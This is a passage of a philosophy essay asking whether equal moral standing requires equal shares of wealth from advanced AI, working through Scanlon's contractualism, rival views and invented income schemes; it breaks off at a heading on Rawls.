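# Equal Moral Standing and Unequal Shares in the Gains from Advanced AI

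## Equal standing, equal shares and the gains from AI

Basic equal standing is the idea that every person counts morally, and counts equally, whatever their talents, wealth, race, sex or country. Many people who accept it deny that it requires equal incomes or equal property. Whether it does is now a practical question, because artificial intelligence (AI) may create a great deal of new wealth, and how that wealth will be divided is still undecided. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) consider a future in which artificial general intelligence and full robotics produce immense output and leave many people unable to earn a decent living. Even if well-paid jobs survive, they write, a larger share of income may go to the owners of capital, which would tend to increase inequality.

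*The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) reports that the US senator Bernie Sanders wants the American public to own half of the AI companies. In *A Piece of the Machine*, the British MP Liam Byrne (2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund. Nearly seven in ten Americans support a compulsory transfer from AI firms, according to *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026). A person could favour any of these measures without having a view on how large each share should be or whether the shares should be equal.

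Some of the philosophical work also leaves this question open. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies such as AI, not merely to have an opportunity to benefit, even if they did not directly help build them. They draw on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where a person is born, humanity's common stock of knowledge and the workings of the global economy. But a universal claim to some benefit is compatible with very unequal benefits, and they grant that people may disagree about how much anyone can claim and whether to divide the dividend evenly.

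### Basic and substantive equality

In *When Does Equality Matter?*, the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes basic moral equality from substantive equality. Basic moral equality is the idea that everyone counts morally, regardless of differences such as race, gender and where they live. Scanlon presupposes this idea, and he regards its growing acceptance as perhaps the most important form of moral progress over the centuries. Substantive equality concerns people's condition in some particular respect, such as wealth or income. Scanlon thinks the case for it does need an argument, and he asks when and why it is morally objectionable that some people are worse off than others.

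A person can believe in equal moral standing without believing in equal shares. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, for example, accepted basic moral equality. Scanlon points out that when Nozick wrote that individuals have rights, he meant all individuals. But Nozick rejected any duty to make people's condition equal in wealth, income or anything else. He thought that a government could keep holdings equal only by constantly interfering with people's freedom to make choices, take risks and enter into contracts.

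Utilitarians reach unequal distributions by a different route. They count each person's happiness equally and prefer whatever produces the largest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) compares a society where Anna has 1 unit of utility and Bob has 100 with one where each has 20. A utilitarian prefers the first because its total is 101 rather than 40. Anna ends up with almost nothing, even though each unit of her utility counts as much as each unit of Bob's.

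The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* distinguishes several claims of increasing strength. Someone who holds that all persons have equal moral and legal standing must also oppose at least some unequal treatment, such as denying political rights to one caste or one sex. A stronger claim is that we have a reason to reduce inequalities in people's opportunities or in how their lives turn out, and deriving it from equal standing alone requires a substantive argument. Some critics deny that the stronger claim follows, and others fear that pursuing it would harm incentives and productivity. A third group, which includes Nozick, thinks that redistribution violates the rights people have as equals.

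The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) states that no conception of just equality can be deduced from moral equality. Philosophers offer competing interpretations of that ideal, which should be judged by how faithful they are to it. This does not help defenders of large inequalities, since their preferred distribution cannot be deduced from moral equality either.

Some reasons for redistribution are not strictly about equality. A transfer from rich to poor may be a good idea simply because the poor gain a lot and the rich lose little. Scanlon remarks that the rich enter into this argument only because they have the money. Strictly egalitarian reasons are comparative, meaning that they are reasons to reduce the difference between what some people have and what others have.

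Scanlon tests this distinction on life expectancy. In the figures he cites, men live on average to 74.2 in the United States, 70.4 in China and only 37.1 in Malawi. He finds the last number appalling but doubts that the gap itself has any fundamental significance. His concern is that Malawians die young when they need not. He then considers a smaller gap within the United States that raises a more clearly egalitarian objection. Life expectancy is 61 for black men in the ten least healthy counties and 76.4 for white men in the ten healthiest. Scanlon thinks this difference is part of what is wrong, because he supposes that public agencies have the same obligations to both groups but have met them less fully for the black men.

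AI gains would raise both types of objection. If people in a poor country went without AI-assisted medicine and died of treatable diseases, their objection would hold regardless of what people elsewhere had. If a government provided AI tutoring to children in some districts but not others, parents could object to the difference itself, even if the government had no obligation to provide any particular level of tutoring.

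Kirby (2017), in *Two Concepts of Basic Equality*, argues that people who affirm basic equality do not all mean the same thing. Some mean what he calls Equal Worth, that each individual's good has equal moral significance, while others mean Equal Authority, that nobody is under the natural authority of anyone else. Kirby finds no logical inconsistency between the two, but he argues that it is nearly impossible to justify equal authority if we start from equal worth. Basic equal standing, as Scanlon describes it, looks closer to Equal Worth, but Equal Authority becomes important once the thing to be shared is a say in decisions.

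### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

In February 1976, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote an essay for The New York Review of Books about DeFunis, a man whom the University of Washington Law School had rejected. The school would have admitted applicants from certain minority groups with his grades and test scores, and DeFunis argued that it had violated his right to equality. Dworkin answered that there are two such rights, a distinction that has since become common in discussions of equality. The right to equal treatment is a right to an equal distribution of some opportunity, resource or burden, as when each citizen has one vote. The right to treatment as an equal is a right to the same respect and concern as anyone else.

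Dworkin gives the example of a parent who has two children with the same disease and one remaining dose of a drug. One child is dying, and the other is merely uncomfortable. A parent who flips a coin to decide who gets the dose gives the children equal chances but does not show them equal concern. Dworkin concluded that the right to treatment as an equal is fundamental, and that the right to equal treatment is derivative and follows from it only in some circumstances.

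One reader, Michael Winger, objected that giving medicine to the child who needs it most is just rational and has nothing to do with equality. In his reply in The New York Review of Books that July, Dworkin said that a parent who cares much more for one child might rationally give the drug to the favourite, even if the favourite needs it somewhat less, but would not be treating the two children as equals. This seems right, and it shows that the principle has some content, because it excludes decisions that would be rational for a person with favourites.

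Dworkin's essay also describes a policy that the principle rules out despite its good purpose. Suppose a law school picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double tuition to pay for scholarships that serve equality of opportunity. The school could raise the same money by spreading the cost over all the students who can afford it, so the special burden on a few is unnecessary. Dworkin thought DeFunis's disadvantage was different, because any admissions standard must place some applicants behind others.

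It is less clear how much this protects the person who loses out. Dworkin allowed a gain to the whole community to outweigh an individual's loss, provided that the school treated the loss as a matter of concern. Scanlon's own test, reasonable rejection, compares individuals' objections to a principle, so it leaves less room for adding up different people's gains in this way.

Treating people as equals may require giving them equal treatment in some cases. Dworkin thought people may have a right to equal treatment in elementary education, because a person without it is unlikely to lead a useful life. He did not consider legal education vital in that way, so he thought nobody has a right to a place just because others have one. Much of the argument about access to AI will depend on where a given service falls between these two. A basic AI tutor or medical adviser might come to resemble elementary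 schooling if ordinary life became hard to manage without one, while access to a very expensive research system might remain more like a place at law school.

### Equal shares and equal outcomes

Equal shares means that each person receives the same amount of what is distributed, while equal outcomes means that people's lives go equally well. Suppose two people each have a total income of $50,000 a year. One is healthy, and the other has an illness that requires $30,000 of care a year, leaving $20,000 for everything else. Despite their equal shares, their outcomes are probably unequal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a disabled person who needs a wheelchair. With the same resources as an able-bodied person, they must either go without mobility or pay for it with money that the other can spend on something else.

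Where needs differ, a government that wants equal outcomes has to give people unequal shares. Few philosophers would accept this in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of welfare that some people need more money to be content only because they have grown used to oysters and fine wine, and it seems unfair to give them a larger share for that reason. So people who agree that illness justifies a larger share may still disagree about what else does.

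Which kind of equality seems appropriate depends partly on why people have a claim. Scanlon borrows a thought experiment from Dworkin in which a wealthy man must divide his estate among children with very different needs. He should give more to those who need more if their claims arise from his duty to provide good lives for them, but divide the estate equally if they are heirs to family wealth that belongs equally to each of them. The gains from AI can likewise be seen as a means for governments to meet their obligations of care, or as the return on knowledge inherited from earlier generations, in which everyone has a share.

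### What there is to share

"AI gains" means the income, capital, services and capabilities that exist only because of advanced AI. Debates about sharing these gains often fail to distinguish several things that a society could distribute on different principles.

Income is the simplest to distribute, since a government can pay it in cash. Owning capital means owning part of the firms, machines or funds that produce the income. Trammell and Ho observe that cash payments give citizens very limited control over this capital, through their votes for the legislators who tax and regulate firms. Shareholders can receive dividends wherever a company moves, and if their shares carry votes, they can also influence what it does. Two people who each receive $50,000 a year from AI, one as a public payment and the other as dividends on voting shares, would therefore have equal incomes but different control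 over the capital.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) treats access to AI systems as a benefit to share in its own right. It warns that AI's current course risks excluding billions of people from meaningful access, especially in Global Majority countries. Cash would not always make up for this, for instance where no company offers a service in the local language. Some capabilities are also positional goods, whose value to the holder depends on how much of them other people have.

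The last good to consider is a say in how companies and governments develop and use AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably have a right to such a say, but they treat it separately from their central claim, which concerns material benefit. Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, likewise name two dangers, that advanced AI may increase inequality and that it may concentrate power. Measures against inequality need not reduce the concentration of power. A population could live comfortably on transfers while a few people made every important decision. This arrangement would be hard to reconcile with Kirby's Equal Authority, even if it gave full weight to everyone's welfare. Conversely, one can accept large differences in income while insisting on equal votes, which are Dworkin's model of a good that citizens should have in strictly equal amounts.

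### Rival views and a worked example

Several positions compete with the demand for equal shares. The priority view holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are", in Derek Parfit's words, quoted by Kirby, regardless of what others have. The sufficiency view holds that everyone should have enough, and that once they do, it does not matter morally how much more some people have. Relational equality holds that equality is chiefly about people relating to one another without domination or stigma. Its defenders care about money mainly for its effect on those relations.

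Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better off worse off without giving anyone else more. Critics of equality object that if inequality is bad in itself, levelling down must be good in some way, which seems irrational. Scanlon describes this objection as largely an academic version of the old charge of envy.

An example helps to distinguish these views. Suppose a society of 100 people must choose among three schemes for sharing its AI gains. The amounts in the table are in thousands of dollars a year.

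| Scheme | Each of 90 people | Each of the other 10 | Total | Part of the total going to the 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 50 | 50 | 5,000 | 10% |
| Moderate | 80 | 400 | 11,200 | about 36% |
| Steep | 55 | 1,000 | 14,950 | about 67% |

All the figures are invented and do not forecast AI's effect on incomes. The totals differ because the example is built on the assumption that how a society divides the gains affects their size, perhaps because the prospect of a large reward attracts more investment and effort. The example is not evidence of whether, or how strongly, real economies behave this way.

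Everyone receives more under Moderate than under Equal: 30 more for each of the ninety and 350 more for each of the ten. Everyone also receives more under Steep than under Equal, though each of the ninety receives only 5 more. The two groups' interests conflict in the choice between Moderate and Steep. Moving from Moderate to Steep costs each of the ninety 25 and brings each of the ten 600, so the ninety together lose 2,250, the ten together gain 6,000 and the total rises by 3,750. Moving from Steep to Moderate would reduce inequality without levelling down, since the ninety would gain, whereas moving from either to Equal would leave all 100 people with less money.

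The table records only yearly income. It does not show whether the ten hold voting shares in AI companies, whether everyone can use the same systems, who decides which scheme the society adopts, or what people need. For example, someone among the ninety whose care costs 30 a year would have 20 left under Equal, 50 under Moderate and 25 under Steep.

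## Scanlon's case for justification to each person without equal shares

Scanlon thinks morality rests on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. On his view, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he writes that he somewhat regrets calling this theory contractualism, because the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He set out the theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) as an account of what people owe one another, which would include the rules for dividing a society's income.

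### How the test works

Suppose someone proposes that society adopt Steep, which pays each of ninety people $55,000 a year and each of ten people $1 million. Testing whether anyone could reasonably reject it takes five steps.

1. State the proposal as a general principle, so that people can consider what it would be like to live under it.
2. Identify the positions people would occupy. Steep has at least two: being one of the ninety and being one of the ten.
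3. For each position, state the complaint of a person who occupies it, meaning that person's own reason for objecting to the principle.
4. Do the same for the alternatives, which here are Equal and Moderate.
5. Compare the strongest complaint against Steep with the strongest complaint against each alternative. If someone has a stronger complaint against Steep than anyone has against Moderate, for example, then that person can reasonably reject Steep.

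The last step compares two people at a time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, people object on their own behalf and not on behalf of a group, so many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh one large one. Scanlon's example is Jones, who has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. The station can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting a football match. A utilitarian who adds up the viewers' pleasure would leave Jones in pain if enough people were watching. But no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones would suffer, so no viewer could reasonably reject a principle that required the station to help.

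People can object to the grounds on which a benefit is given out, as well as to its effects on their money or well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that will survive as long as at least 90% of people stay off it. If a rule allowed only a privileged racial minority to walk on the grass, other people could reject it because it used race to assign the privilege, even if they would prefer a rule under which nobody walked there. The same objection could apply to AI gains. The table of schemes does not show how people came to be among the ten. If a government had picked them by race, each of the ninety would have a complaint that extra income would not resolve.

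The test also differs from a vote or a bargain because it depends on whether people could reasonably object, not on whether they do. A rich person cannot defeat a principle by holding out for better terms, and a poor person who has grown used to poverty still has a complaint.

### Where equal standing comes in

Scanlon thinks we owe each person a justification that takes their reasons "just as seriously as anyone else's". This is how basic equal standing enters his theory. It requires us to take everyone's reasons into account and to treat similar reasons as equally important, whoever has them. If the incomes of a software engineer and a cleaner would both fall from $80,000 to $55,000, and the two are alike in other relevant ways, their complaints are equally strong.

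Requiring justification to each person does not give each person a veto. Scanlon contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who thought that a moral principle must give every citizen sufficient reason, by that citizen's own standards, to prefer it to having no principle at all. Scanlon objects that a single person who thinks the needy are undeserving could then defeat any duty to help them. Gaus saw his requirement as a way of respecting everyone, but Scanlon questions whether it respects the people who need help.

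This kind of equality does not require equal shares. It gives similar reasons the same weight, but people in different positions have different reasons, so they need not receive the same amount. For example, each of the ninety has a complaint against Equal, because they would receive $30,000 a year less than under Moderate. The ten have a larger complaint. Nobody has a complaint about money against Moderate, because nobody would receive more under Equal. So if only money matters, anyone could reasonably reject Equal.

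Arneson (2014) sets out a familiar version of this argument based on the Pareto norm, under which it is unacceptable to leave a situation as it is if we could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. A person we could help in this way has a valid complaint if we do not. One of the ninety could reasonably ask why they should go without $30,000 a year so that ten other people will not be richer than they are.

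This result depends on which schemes are available. Moderate produces a total of $11.2 million. If society could divide this total equally, everyone would get $112,000, and each of the ninety would have a complaint against Moderate because it gives them $32,000 less. In the example, society can't do this because the total is assumed to depend on how it is divided. Someone who defends a real inequality in this way has to show that the more equal scheme with the same total is not available, which is an empirical claim about investment and effort.

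### Moderate against Steep

The choice between Moderate and Steep is harder because each of the ninety would lose $25,000 under Steep and each of the ten would lose $600,000 under Moderate. If only the size of the loss mattered, the ten would have by far the stronger complaint, and society should choose Steep. But the strength of a complaint probably also depends on how well off the person would be, and each of the ten would still have $400,000 under Moderate.

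In *Should Losses Count?*, Voorhoeve combines the two considerations by converting each person's well-being into a moral value, which rises by less and less as the person becomes better off. The size of a person's complaint is the moral value they lose by not getting the option that is best for them. He illustrates this by using the square root of well-being as its moral value. A council must choose between improving a park for Bob and removing a wall that blocks Ann's view of the sea. Removing the wall would raise Ann from 49 to 79 units of well-being, whereas improving the park would keep Bob at 52 instead of 48. Ann's complaint against the park is 1.9 and Bob's complaint against removing the wall is only 0.3, so the council should remove the wall. If Bob were instead so badly off that the same 4 units would take him from 0 to 4, his complaint would be 2, slightly stronger than Ann's.

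We can apply the same method to the two schemes, using incomes in thousands of dollars. The scales in this table differ in how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as a person gets richer.

| Scale | Importance of an extra dollar after income doubles | Complaint of each of the 90 against Steep | Complaint of each of the 10 against Moderate | Stronger complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Income itself | 100% | 25 | 600 | The ten |
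| Square root of income | 71% | 1.5 | 11.6 | The ten |
| Logarithm of income | 50% | 0.37 | 0.92 | The ten |
| −1/income | 25% | 0.0057 | 0.0015 | The ninety |

The ten still win on the logarithmic scale, even though an extra dollar there is only half as important to someone with twice the income. On the −1/income scale, where it is a quarter as important, the ninety win easily. Among scales of this type, the verdict changes when the extra dollar is about 38% as important to the person with twice the income. Whether equal standing permits Steep therefore depends on how much stronger a complaint becomes when the person making it is badly off.

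Some of the ninety may be worse off than others. The person in the earlier example whose care costs $30,000 a year would have $50,000 left under Moderate but only $25,000 under Steep. This person's complaint on the logarithmic scale is 0.69, still less than 0.92, but the verdict would now change at about 47% instead of 38%. Since only the strongest complaint counts, a scheme could be acceptable to a typical member of the ninety and still fail because of what it does to someone who is ill.

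Scanlon agrees that being badly off makes a difference, but he has not said how much. In his 1998 book he considered whether to relieve some of one person's great pain or do more for someone in little pain. He thought the first person's greater pain strengthened their claim, even though we could do less for them. In his 2025 paper he is inclined to agree that the strength of a reason for relieving someone's pain or prolonging their life may vary with how badly off they would be without help. But he would probably distrust the exact numbers in the table, because he doubts that we have any clear idea of a reason's strength apart from judgments about whether it is sufficient in a given case.

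The table also omits reasons that arise from living under a principle over a long time. Scanlon raises such reasons in reply to Derek Parfit, who imagined that Grey could give White many more years of life by giving up an organ, which would shorten his own life by a few years. Parfit thought Scanlon's theory implied that Grey must do so. Scanlon replies that we have to consider a general rule under which people must surrender their organs whenever someone else would benefit more. Everyone would lose secure possession of their own body, and White could not count on keeping the new organ. Both income groups could also appeal to security. The ten could say they need to know what they will be allowed to keep, and the ninety could say a low income leaves them exposed to every illness or rise in rent.

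### Whether complaints should add up

Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, argues that comparing single complaints is the wrong way to avoid the conclusions of utilitarianism. In his examples, Jack and many other people are aged 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives. In the first case, doctors can either let Jack live to 70 instead of 30, or let the others live to 75 instead of 70. Scanlon's theory favours treating Jack, which Parfit finds fairly plausible as long as the others are not too numerous. In the second case, everyone will die at 30 without treatment, and the doctors can either let Jack live to 70 or let everybody, including Jack, live to 35. Jack's complaint is still the largest, since he stands to lose 35 years and nobody else more than five. The theory therefore implies that the doctors should let Jack live to 70, even if a million others will die at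 30 as a result.

Parfit thinks this is clearly false. In his view, Jack has the stronger claim in the first case because he would otherwise be much worse off than the others, which is not true in the second case. Parfit concludes that Scanlon should let people appeal to the benefits to a whole group. He also thinks Scanlon should give more weight to what Parfit calls the Contractualist Priority View, that people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse off they are.

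Adding up the complaints would greatly affect the choice between Moderate and Steep. The ten would still have the larger total complaint if we counted only money, at 6,000 to 2,250. But the ninety would have the larger total on the logarithmic scale, at 33.7 to 9.2, and even on the square-root scale, at about 138 to 116. So someone who adds up complaints needs only a modest concern for the worse off to prefer Moderate, while someone who compares them one by one needs a strong concern.

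Scanlon has moved some way towards his critics and now says it was a mistake to compare each person's reason with only the strongest reason on the other side. Suppose a lifeguard can save either one swimmer on a rock or five on another. In deciding whether to object to a principle of saving the five, the lone swimmer has to consider all five people's reasons, which together make the objection unreasonable. Scanlon still thinks that a reason for rejecting a principle must belong to a single person, so the five cannot pool theirs into one large complaint. But one of the five could object to a principle that would let the lifeguard save the lone swimmer instead. The lone swimmer's reason is balanced by that of another member of the five, which leaves nothing to oppose the objector's own.

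Scanlon acknowledges that this argument works only when everyone has the same thing at stake. To extend it to unequal losses, we would need to know how many smaller losses balance a larger one, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of that. If the figures on the logarithmic scale gave the right weights, the losses of about 25 of the ninety would balance those of all ten, and each of the remaining 65 would have an unopposed complaint against Steep. Scanlon's revised view could therefore favour Moderate on a scale where his earlier view favours Steep.

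Scanlon also thinks that some reasons are irrelevant to a decision and so do not add up. In the Jones case, he now holds that the viewers' enjoyment does not count against relieving severe pain, however many viewers there are. The complaints of the ninety would be hard to dismiss in this way, since each of them would lose nearly a third of their income.

Voorhoeve raises a different problem. A person can have a large complaint simply because one option would have been extraordinarily good for them. He imagines 900 people spread around the coast of an island, all with a disease that gets steadily worse until a driver brings them the treatment. The coastal road is one-way. On the first route, a person called One gets the treatment on day 1, Two on day 2, and so on until Nine Hundred gets it on day 900. On the second route, Nine Hundred gets it first, on day 2, and everyone else waits two days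 longer than on the first route. Nine Hundred's complaint against the first route is a delay of 898 days, while nobody has a complaint of more than two days against the second. Comparing complaints therefore favors the second route, even though treatment then comes a day later at every place in the queue, from the best to the worst.

Voorhoeve concludes that we should not measure complaints this way. The ten resemble Nine Hundred in that their complaint against Moderate is large only because Steep would pay them so much. Suppose someone proposed a fourth scheme that paid the ten $10 million each and left the ninety with almost nothing. On the definition Voorhoeve uses, the ten's complaint against Moderate would grow, even though Moderate had not changed and nobody would seriously consider the new scheme.

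Adding up the complaints would give the right answer on the island, but Voorhoeve points out that minimising the sum of losses in moral value is the same as maximising total moral value. This is the priority view, so talk of complaints adds nothing. Otsuka (2018), in *How it makes a moral difference that one is worse off…*, defends a position between the two. He agrees with Scanlon that it matters whether a person is worse off than they could have been, but he thinks it also matters how good a distribution is regardless of who occupies which place in it. This seems a sensible response to the island case, but it means giving up the idea that justification to each person is all that matters.

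### Whether the test is circular

A common objection is that we cannot learn anything new from the test. It seems that people can reasonably reject a principle because it permits wrongful acts, but if so, we must already know which acts are wrong to apply the test, and therefore do not need it. The same objection arises if people can reject a principle because it is unfair.

Contractualists reply that wrongness and overall unfairness cannot count as complaints in the test, because they are what the test concludes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, being wrong is not something that happens to an individual. One of the ninety therefore cannot object to Steep by calling it unfair, but can object to having $55,000 when $80,000 was possible, or to a rule that favours people of another race. We can say whether Steep is unfair only after comparing these objections with other people's.

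Another version of the objection is that Scanlon assumes the equality his theory is supposed to explain. He grants that requiring everyone's reasons to count, and similar reasons to count equally, is plausibly a moral condition, and that the theory would not be a plausible account of morality without it. But he thinks whether an argument is circular depends on its purpose. He wants to explain why we have reason to take moral standards seriously, and his answer is that living with other people on terms we can justify to them is an appealing way to live. That answer would be circular if he said that others are morally entitled to such treatment, but he does not.

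I find no circle in this reply, but it does limit what the theory can achieve.

Scanlon's argument contains nothing to persuade someone who sees no appeal in living with others on terms that can be justified to each person, and it cannot prove that everyone counts equally to someone who denies it. It shows only what follows from basic equal standing for people who already accept it.

The strength of complaints is also difficult to judge. Scanlon admits that whether an interest is relevant to a decision is, broadly speaking, a moral question, and that judgments about the sufficiency of reasons may seem much less clear than the conclusions they are meant to explain. For example, if people choose the −1/income scale in the table because it favours Moderate, the test gives their view about Moderate no independent support. They could avoid this by using other cases, such as Parfit's cases about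 years of life, to settle on a scale before looking at what it implies for incomes.

### Six objections to inequality

Comparing complaints also requires knowing what people can reasonably complain about. Scanlon takes this up in his book *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), though it is not obvious how closely the book depends on his contractualism. According to *Review Of "Why Does Inequality Matter?" By T. Scanlon* (2018), it does not rely on that theory. In a review also titled *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, Wolff finds the theory's presence "very light yet very consequential", because Scanlon assumes that a society must justify its arrangements to everyone. Both descriptions seem fair, because people who reject contractualism can still accept the book's objections to inequality, and contractualists can treat those objections as complaints to compare.

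The Harvard Kennedy School (2018) summarises six objections:

1. An agent who owes some good to several people shows unequal concern for their interests.
2. Inequality involves or produces objectionable differences in status.
3. It gives the rich unacceptable control over the lives of people who have less.
4. It makes economic institutions procedurally unfair, or deprives some people of a real opportunity to take part in them.
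5. It makes political institutions unfair.
6. Inequality in income and wealth is itself unfair when nobody can justify the institutions that produce it.

On the last of these, Scanlon (2019) argues in *Precis of why does inequality matter?* that natural property rights and desert cannot justify institutions that generate inequality. Defenders of such institutions must point to the benefits they bring, even to people who have less. Moderate and Steep both bring such benefits compared with Equal, so this requirement alone does not settle the choice between those two.

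### Unequal concern

Scanlon's main example of unequal concern is a town that is obligated to pave the streets for all its residents. He assumes that the town does not owe them any particular standard of paving, so they could not object to the condition of their streets if everyone's were the same. But if the town repaves the streets more often in rich neighbourhoods, or where the mayor's friends live, people elsewhere can object that it owes the same thing to all its residents and has done more for some of them without a good reason.

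Unequal results do not always show unequal concern. Wolff gives the example of a town that paves the streets of the rich first because the ground or climate there makes the work more urgent. Poorer residents have no complaint in that case, unless such decisions always seem to favor the rich. A lottery can also show equal concern, even though some people win and others lose. If a health service could offer an AI-designed treatment to only a tenth of the patients who needed it, and all of them needed it equally, it could choose who received it by lot.

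Similarly, it does not strike Scanlon as a problem that women generally live longer than men. He would find it more troubling if men lived longer, because we might then suspect that boys were getting better nutrition and men better medical care.

Equal concern can nevertheless give an agency reason to provide equally. Suppose an agency supplies running water to two districts, one for fewer hours a day than the other. Scanlon thinks the agency has a stronger reason to add an hour in the district with less water, until the two districts have the same. This may be because the extra hour does more good there, or because the same amount of good matters more when people have less. Scanlon often finds it very difficult to tell which explanation is correct.

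This resembles the priority view, but Scanlon does not accept that view in general. The agency's stronger reason to help the worse-off district depends on its having the same obligation to both districts. He also thinks other objections to inequality do not reduce to stronger reasons for helping the worse off.

Scanlon's comparison of life expectancy in Malawi and in American counties depends on the same kind of obligation. He concludes that asking whether levelling down would help is not a good way to detect whether an objection is about equality, because the answer is the same in both cases. If people in rich countries began to die younger, nobody would be consoled by the smaller gap between them and Malawians. If a new disease killed only white men in the United States, nobody would welcome the reduction in inequality. The objection in the American case is to public agencies' unequal treatment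 of the two groups, and making white men die younger would not correct that.

Malawians might also have a complaint of injustice if other people's wrongdoing helped cause their short lives. Scanlon notes that this would still not be a complaint about inequality. If a thief empties someone's bank account, the victim objects to the theft, not to being poorer than other people.

Wolff observes that the World Health Organization gives male life expectancy in Malawi as 61, far above the 37.1 in Scanlon's book. Scanlon's figure for black men in the ten least healthy American counties is also 61. The correction weakens Scanlon's description of the Malawian figure as appalling, but it may make the contrast clearer. If the two groups of men can expect to live equally long, a difference between their complaints has to come from what somebody owes them, not from how short their lives are.

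### Who owes AI benefits to everyone

People can therefore complain of unequal concern over AI only if some agent owes the benefits of AI to all of them. Governments are the best candidates, since Scanlon says they clearly have such obligations to their citizens, as parents do to their children. He mentions education and medical care among the goods an agent may owe. The parents in the earlier example, whose district had no AI tutoring, would thus have such a complaint against their government.

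A private company is in a different position. Scanlon says of the Jones case that a cable company may have obligations to individual viewers because it has led them to expect an uninterrupted match and perhaps taken their money for it. By the same reasoning, an AI company owes its customers the service it has sold them, but it does not follow that it owes the same service to people who bought a cheaper one or nothing. If a government pays the company to serve every resident, however, residents can complain to the government about unequal provision.

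An agent with the required obligation is harder to find across borders. Scanlon doubts that we all owe benefits in this way to people in general. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit from AI, but even if their argument succeeds, it does not identify an agent who owes everyone the same benefits. But Scanlon does not think the relevant institutions must belong to a single state. If governments created an international fund with a duty to share AI gains among all countries, and it favoured some of them for no good reason, people in the others could object on grounds of unequal concern. Until such an institution exists, their objections will have to rest on other grounds, such as need or past injustice.

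Even within one country, the complaint depends on how the money reaches people. Suppose a public fund that owes every citizen a dividend pays $80,000 to each of the ninety and $400,000 to each of the ten. The fund's managers would need a special justification for the difference, which they might have if the larger payments raised everyone's income. Now suppose the fund pays $80,000 to each of the 100 people, and each of the ten receives another $320,000 from AI companies they own. The incomes are the same, but the fund has treated everyone alike. Someone who objected to the ten's extra income would have to challenge the rules of ownership or argue, as the philosopher John Rawls did, that members of a society begin with equal claims to what they produce together.

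## The case for starting from equal shares

Scanlon's test compares people's complaints against every available scheme, without favouring an equal division at the outset. Many egalitarians think equality should be the starting point. They reason that if nobody counts for more than anyone else, an equal division needs no defence, while anyone who wants a different division has to give a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egalitarianism describes egalitarians as people who presume in favour of equality and find departures from it suspect at first sight.

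### The presumption of equality

Gosepath (2014), in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, defends this idea as a rule for dividing any social good. Under this rule, everyone should receive the same amount unless a relevant difference between people justifies unequal amounts on grounds everyone could accept. In his example, a parent divides a cake among children who all want as large a slice as possible. If no child can give a convincing reason for a larger slice, the parent should cut equal slices.

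The presumption of equal shares applies only where no other reason justifies unequal ones. An adult and a child have equal claims to adequate nutrition, but the adult needs more calories and so should get more food. Need, merit and acquired rights might all justify unequal shares. If they settled who should get everything, the presumption would never apply, so a person could accept it and still favour a very unequal society.

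Gosepath admits that philosophers rarely argue for the presumption, and he rejects two easy arguments for it. The rule that we should treat like cases alike does not help, because we can apply it only when we know the cases are alike. Our intuition about the cake is weak evidence, since it may come from the parent's duty to care equally for the children.

His own argument has two premises. Justice requires adequate and impartial consideration of everyone's claims, and a norm is justified only if free and equal people could rationally agree to it. If one person gets less than another and nobody can point to a relevant difference between them, nobody can give the person with less a reason for it. Only an equal division leaves nobody in this position.

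Gosepath argues that neither drawing lots nor leaving things as they are justifies unequal shares by itself. The loser of a lottery can still ask why they should accept less, unless everyone agreed to the lottery beforehand, and existing holdings need a justification too. He concludes that a society may take away an advantage that its owner cannot justify and divide it equally. This would call into question the present ownership of AI companies as well as their future profits.

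Critics see a logical mistake in the presumption. Räikkä (2019), in *Distribution and ignorance*, quotes D. E. Browne and Richard Norman, who point out that having no reason to treat people differently is not the same as having a reason to treat them alike. Norman thinks that without some positive reason, an equal division is as arbitrary as any other. Räikkä answers that presumptions are practical tools for people who have to decide without knowing enough. He imagines an employer who has promised to pay two builders with two paintings, divided according to their efficiency, but cannot find out who was more efficient. If she gives them one each, at most one painting goes to the wrong person, whereas if she gives both to one builder, both may.

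This defence weakens as evidence comes in. In a later version of the example, witnesses make it 85% likely that builder A deserves both paintings, 10% likely that each builder deserves one and 5% likely that B deserves both. Giving both to A would put an average of 0.2 paintings in the wrong hands, compared with 0.9 if each builder got one. Räikkä thinks the employer may give both to A, even though she cannot fully justify the claim that A deserves them. He therefore rejects Gosepath's demand for a justification that holds for everyone concerned.

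The choice between Equal and Moderate could depend on how much proof we require. Suppose there is an 85% chance that promising the ten $400,000 each would raise the total to $11.2 million, as Moderate assumes, and a 15% chance that the total would stay at $5 million. If it stayed at $5 million and the ten still took their $400,000 each, the ninety would be left with about $11,000 each. Someone who insists on proof would stay with Equal, while someone who weighs the odds might accept Moderate but would have good reason to pay the ten only as the extra income arrived.

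### Rawls's benchmark of equality

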